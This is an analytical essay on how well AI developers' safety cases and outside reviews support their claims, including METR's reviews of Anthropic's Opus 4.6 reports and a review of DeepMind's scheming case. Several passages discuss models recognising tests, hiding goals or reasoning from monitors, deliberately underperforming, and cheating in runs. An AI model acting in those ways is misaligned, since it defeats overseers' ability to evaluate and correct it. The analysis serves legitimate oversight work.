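The low agreement in the first row is misleading, because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances. The second row is a fairer measure. A found four of B's eight faults, which suggests that A caught about half the faults in the document. If so, the document contained about 20 faults, and both reviewers missed about six. This estimate is very rough, and it is too low if both reviewers tended to notice the same easy faults. In the last row, the reviewers later decided that one of A's three marks was a mistake.

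The figures for relevance are more worrying. Not counting "using the wrong reasons", A marked eight relevance faults, such as red herrings, in the two airspace cases, and B marked none. A had more experience of logic and argumentation, so training may help, but a comparison of two people cannot establish that. The reviewers also decided for themselves what counted as a fault.

A controlled trial would give better evidence. Greenwell and colleagues planned several in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with or without the list, but their 2006 paper contains only the plan. Gohar and colleagues first tried their taxonomy on a drone safety case of their own and left user studies to future work.

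Language models could in principle read every test report that a safety case cites, which few human reviewers have time to do. Gohar and colleagues call recent attempts to find defeaters with language models promising, but say the models cover only certain kinds of defeater, sometimes invent things, and still need human oversight. They give no detection rates, so their summary does not show how often a model would notice that a test was run on the wrong version of the system.

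Researchers could test reviewers by planting known gaps in otherwise sound safety cases, for instance by changing the version number in a test report, and counting how many each reviewer finds. They would also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer or model that objected to every link would find every gap.

### What a test report has to disclose

A reviewer can follow the five steps only if the testers recorded the necessary details. For public tests of chemical and biological knowledge, STREAM's checklist asks for most of them:

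| What the reviewer needs to compare | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model version tested |
| Configuration | The safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques |
| Property | The type of question, the scoring method, and an example question with a response |
| Conditions | The threat the test is relevant to, and results under other test conditions |
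| A result that would count against the claim | Scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and evidence that would change the overall conclusion |

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked three reports from that spring against STREAM's 23 criteria. They chose the reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they were among the most detailed. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. None met the other seven, which include three needed to check relevance: an example question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what would have falsified the developer's conclusions.

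Individual tests scored lower than these combined figures. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. No Gemini test met more than 5 of 19, and the best Claude Opus 4 test met 11 of 23.

A small detail such as the answer format can change what a test result means. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%. Someone could have cited this as evidence that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems. The test's creators later used a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that further improvement may not have been measurable with the easier format. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and the creators had not yet published their recommendation about the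 format, but a reader could not have known that the choice mattered.

Anthropic's report describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons only in general terms. Without example questions, readers cannot tell whether the set tests recall of facts or planning, which are different properties, so a reviewer cannot complete that row of her comparison. Google's report had no comparison with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added one, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. Without those figures, a reader could see that Gemini had improved but not whether its scores were high enough to count against a claim of safety.

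The study covers three reports in one field of risk, and its ratings required judgement. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the counts may not describe reports from 2026. STREAM's checklist includes the version tested, but not how that version differs from the one on sale. The 2026 audits found that outsiders could not fully trace this difference for any developer.

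A broader survey covers that point as well as assumptions, where a linking premise would normally appear. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators name the changes that would make a result obsolete, such as further training or a new component. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). Twelve of the 20 stated some assumptions, but none did so comprehensively. The reports averaged only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access to the system and their resources. That category includes whether safeguards were switched on, which a reviewer must know to compare configurations.

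Developers have some good reasons to leave details out, since a full account of elicitation might help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest hiding the sensitive parts of an example question and giving the full elicitation details to an independent third party, who can publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice. To check for a relevance gap, the third party would also need to see the claim that the developer cites the tests to support.

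## What outside reviews of frontier AI safety arguments found

Three detailed outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments came out between March and May 2026. METR, the research organisation behind RE-Bench, wrote the two about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a team of six wrote the third, about a Google DeepMind safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times but found important parts of the evidence weak. Its reviews therefore bear on whether a relevance gap matters when the claim is true, a question that accidents such as the 737 MAX crashes cannot settle.

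### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers several kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI models could automate research and development. Sudden progress in weapons or in AI itself might upset the balance of power between countries, and an AI with dangerous goals might use new technology to escape human control. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 as very low because it believed the model could not yet automate the work.

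Anthropic's tests gave little support to this inability claim. Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on a second set would rule out a model's being equal to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so this test could no longer rule that out. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

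Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer Anthropic offered respondents was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people first chose a higher answer. Three of them called a replacement likely, and two called it already possible. When Anthropic contacted these five again, four gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

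The survey could not distinguish a very low chance from a substantial one, because someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Surveying 1,600 employees instead of 16 would not have helped. METR graded the missing lower options as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one, which seems right. It recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

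Anthropic had some reason to contact the five employees again. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that suggested danger, so it would not have corrected an employee who answered "unlikely" because she mistakenly had a harder threshold in mind.

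The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic put "ASL 4", the stricter safety level it was deciding whether to rule out, in the title. It also placed the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor.

To get from the survey to a very low risk of catastrophe, a reader has to accept at least five linking premises:

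| Linking premise | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Staff can judge what the model could do with better software | METR's earlier trials with programmers made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work well |
| A chance below 50% is a very low chance | It could be 49% |
| The version that staff used behaves like the final one | Anthropic noted that some of their experience came from other checkpoints |
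| The danger begins only when AI can automate research fully | AI might run every experiment while people choose the direction, and progress could still speed up enormously |
| AI research will be automated before other dangerous fields | Anthropic gave no explicit argument for this, though METR thinks it is probably true |

The survey provided some evidence that Opus 4.6 was not plainly capable of a researcher's job, but much weaker evidence that it could not become capable with some effort. If the model had obviously been able to do the job, more of the 16 respondents would presumably have insisted that it could. Staff also named specific weaknesses, such as the model's inability to manage a vague task for a week.

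### How METR rated the argument

METR graded Anthropic's claims separately for reasoning, for the information supplied, and for whether METR agreed. The three most important claims received these grades in the updated review:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
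| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR did not accept the step from capability to risk in the middle row, though it accepted the claims on either side. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic's private material, such as examples of the model's mistakes, was useful, but METR still needed the outside evidence to consider the risk very low.

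METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. A flaw's grade therefore depends partly on what METR knows from other sources. METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and might have graded some issues as critical. Someone scanning the review for critical issues will find none and could easily infer that Anthropic's evidence was adequate.

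METR (2026) wrote two versions of its review and advised readers to use the original, which assesses the report as Anthropic first presented it. In that version, METR also raised a significant issue with the information, because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey did. Neither correction would have changed the range of probabilities that the lowest answer covered. METR gave its "sufficient" grades for information on the assumption that Anthropic would make the first correction.

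Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR said that Anthropic had made no redactions, and that METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. The published review still contained serious criticism. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. But a reviewer who knows that the developer can block publication may still soften their wording, and readers cannot check for that.

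METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) independently assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which participated, instead of reviewing a developer's safety argument. This approach lets a reviewer choose evidence that bears on the risk rather than start with whatever the developer cited.

### Whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals

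METR had already criticised the same survey in March, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report covers the risk that Opus 4.6 might work against its users, for example by hiding flaws in code or spoiling safety research. Anthropic cited the survey in that report as the main evidence of limits on what the model could do by itself. METR objected that "0 of 16" overstated the result, and doubted that a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous ability as it emerged. At the time, METR believed that all five people had changed their answers, and only later learned that one had not.

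Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment, a collection of tests and monitoring, had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals. In the March review, METR agreed and found no significant fault with the reasoning. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR found significant issues with this claim and rated its own view as uncertain.

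Anthropic's assessment found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, which is a measured claim. Concluding that the model has none also requires a linking premise, that the assessment would have found them. A model that could recognise an artificial test and behave well in it might produce the same clean result as a harmless model. METR thought that models could recognise Anthropic's scenarios as artificial, and it wanted to know how often they did and how this changed their behaviour. It also knew of milder misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Anthropic's case against three of its eight routes to catastrophe depended on the assessment, so METR considered that case weaker too.

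METR also questioned the use of evidence about one model version to support a claim about another. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.5. After seeing private information about the changes in training, METR judged them too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It asked for experiments showing that changes of this size had not affected such behaviour in the past. METR's own tests weakly support this doubt. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, but it had used different equipment and detection methods.

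Another objection concerned Anthropic's search for signs that the model could reason in ways people cannot follow. Anthropic hoped that a result from mathematics would apply more widely, since mathematics should benefit from such reasoning more than most subjects. METR thought this unlikely, because a model that is deciding whether to cheat has a stronger reason to hide its thoughts. If it didn't hide them, a monitor might notice and prompt the model's developers to change the training.

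Anthropic revised its report in early March, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not given a testable description of the abilities a model would need for sabotage. The review improved the argument within about three weeks. Doubts about the model's awareness of tests would take new experiments to resolve.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It added that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident in this conclusion.

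### Google DeepMind's scheming case

The third review examined a safety case that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation, for instance of how people monitor it.
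2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Google DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on tasks that stood in for the real abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers describe working about one day a week each for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. For each ability, they asked whether the tests measured it, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They graded a narrow claim and a broader one separately:

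| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Current models do not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that these tests measure | Moderate |
| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

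Support is therefore one grade weaker for the claim about the deployed system than for the claim about the test, partly because Google DeepMind did not specify whether "the AI model" included tools, long-term memory or other surrounding software. Any of these might help a model hide its actions or understand its situation. Google DeepMind also did not say whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's approximately 185,000 employees.

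The reviewers also noted that Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming in the tests. The second premise requires the model to lack only one of two abilities, so in principle it could still hold if one set of tests were wrong. But a model that underperformed on purpose could fail both sets, which would remove the apparent safety margin.

The evidence for the first premise also had a relevance gap. Google DeepMind cited two works on the risks of advanced AI to show that a dangerous model needs at least "basic" situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the two works support at most a weaker premise, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Google DeepMind also promised "threat modelling and examples" to support the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short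 comparison with human employees, whom oversight has usually prevented from sabotaging their companies.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

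The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures are weaker evidence than they look. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss falls well short of that. Both failures were also accidents. An AI that intended harm might need more stealth to get its change accepted, because colleagues could recognise it as sabotage. The CrowdStrike failure still shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage under ordinary controls, and Google DeepMind had not explained why an AI could never get such a change accepted.

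The review gives only qualified support to the formal weighing of evidence. Two members of the team tried it with confirmation theory and found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful". The team published no numbers in the main text because the estimates were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The team's main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results applied in deployment, which no formula could settle. The team's doubts are more persuasive because one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop the method.

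The reviewers could not tell whether this safety case had influenced Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise, but they judged it by the standards for a real deployment decision. If it was an exercise, some of the criticism is harsh, since researchers exploring a form of argument do not need to document every system and team it might apply to. The reviewers praised the safety case's clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters, some about the limits of human oversight, but maintained that its argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

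The review took four person-months, which is a lot of work for one round of comments on a product that may be out of date within a year. The reviewers found some of the gaps very early, and said that with closer contact they might have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information before going further.

### Results that would have indicated danger

Google DeepMind was unusual in writing out its safety argument. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic interpreted their tests for biological and hacking risks. He found that the companies seldom explained why the results indicated safety or what results would have changed their conclusions.

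The clearest example concerns OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said that some of its models were close to being able to help beginners create known biological threats but could not yet do so. It cited four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. These scores do not prove that o3 could help a beginner, but OpenAI did not say what scores would have changed its conclusion, so a reader cannot tell how the tests supported it.

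The other cases vary in seriousness. OpenAI's claim about hacking rested partly on its models' inability to "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level exercises, yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind also gave no thresholds for hacking, but Stein-Perlman thought its scores were low enough to suggest safety. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many biology tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. To argue that Claude Sonnet 4 needed no stronger protections, it repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which is not reassuring because Anthropic believed Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities.

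By February 2026, Anthropic was more explicit, at least about automated research. It gave the 0.6 threshold, said what the threshold was meant to rule out, explained that the test's designer had chosen it by judgement, and reported that Opus 4.6 had scored above it. This was an improvement on the practice that Stein-Perlman described. Scoring above the threshold did not prove that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, so Anthropic could reasonably look for other evidence.

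Anthropic turned to evidence that had no comparable threshold. It did not state how many of the 16 staff would have had to answer "likely" for it to change its conclusion. When five gave answers that pointed towards danger, it asked them again. The sabotage report had a similar omission. METR noted that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals, so readers could not tell whether the misbehaviour it had observed was too much.

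Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's study of the 2026 system card. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that Anthropic had placed some worrying safety results under reassuring headlines. These included a finding by the UK government's AI institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and thought that Anthropic was more open than its competitors in some other respects. Developers would find it harder to report a decline under a favourable heading if they had said in advance how large a decline they would accept.

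### Whether a relevance gap matters when the claim is true

There are sensible reasons not to worry. Anthropic said that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and METR agreed after seeing private material and running its own tests. A better survey would presumably have led to the same decision. Safety staff have limited time, and improving the argument for a harmless model leaves them less time to work on dangerous ones. Reviewers who treated every badly supported claim as false could also do harm by delaying safe products and teaching developers to ignore their reviews.

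This argument works best in retrospect, for a single decision about a single model. Anthropic had to judge Opus 4.6 in February, before the model had been in public use for months. A developer cannot use evidence from public use to justify a release, because that evidence doesn't exist until after the release. Even then the evidence is limited, since a company that used the model to automate its own research might not announce it.

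The argument is much weaker when the developer uses the same method on its next model. The following numbers are invented. Suppose every safe model passes an assessment, and compare a method that catches nine dangerous models in ten with one that catches none:

| Chance of danger before the assessment | After a pass, good method | After a pass, useless method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
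| 30% | 4% | 30% |

With a weak model, the useless method seems to work. The developer correctly concludes that the risk is low, but it was already low before the method was used. As models improve and the risk grows, the developer can keep reporting that it is low.

If four models pass and all four prove safe, a useless method would have the same record as a good one. Only a dangerous model would reveal the difference, and by then the developer may have released it. The developer could instead try the method on a model it knows has the ability in question. If experienced staff still ticked "below 50%" for a system that was already doing an entry-level researcher's job, the developer would know not to rely on their answers.

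Anthropic's survey was better than the useless method, because staff would probably notice a model that could clearly do their jobs. METR was concerned about a less obvious change, and Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". This seems to have already begun with Opus 4.6, since five people initially gave a higher answer.

In an older example, Anthropic used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, to help rule out dangerous abilities. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic said with Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its version of the test had become saturated and was no longer valid for this purpose. With the Claude 4 models, it reported that they were below the threshold and did not mention its earlier warning. By Anthropic's own earlier assessment, this result could not show whether the models were safe.

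Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August, within six months of the February report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also saw signs that its models were improving faster at automated research. This does not show that the earlier conclusion about Opus 4.6 was wrong, and METR had pointed out that neither Anthropic's argument nor its own review applied to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. But a reader who remembered only that METR agreed the risk was very low might have applied that conclusion to later models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

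A relevance gap can also hide a current problem. In February Anthropic listed filters against biological weapons among its protections for Opus 4.6, and said it assessed them through red-teaming and bug bounties. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. If none of those people sought help with a weapon, Anthropic's low estimate of the risk may have been correct throughout. But tests of the filters were not evidence about the safety of a route without them. Anyone who dismissed that gap because the overall claim seemed true would have had less reason to look for the missing filters. METR had not reviewed this part of the report.

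How much effort a developer puts into closing a gap should depend on what could happen if the claim were false, and how soon. For a model that is far from dangerous, a short statement that staff consider it too weak may be enough, if the developer presents this as a judgement rather than a test result. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have kept its conclusion but described the survey as weak evidence, relied more on independent tests of how long a task the model could complete, and specified a result on those tests at which the conclusion would no longer hold for the next model.
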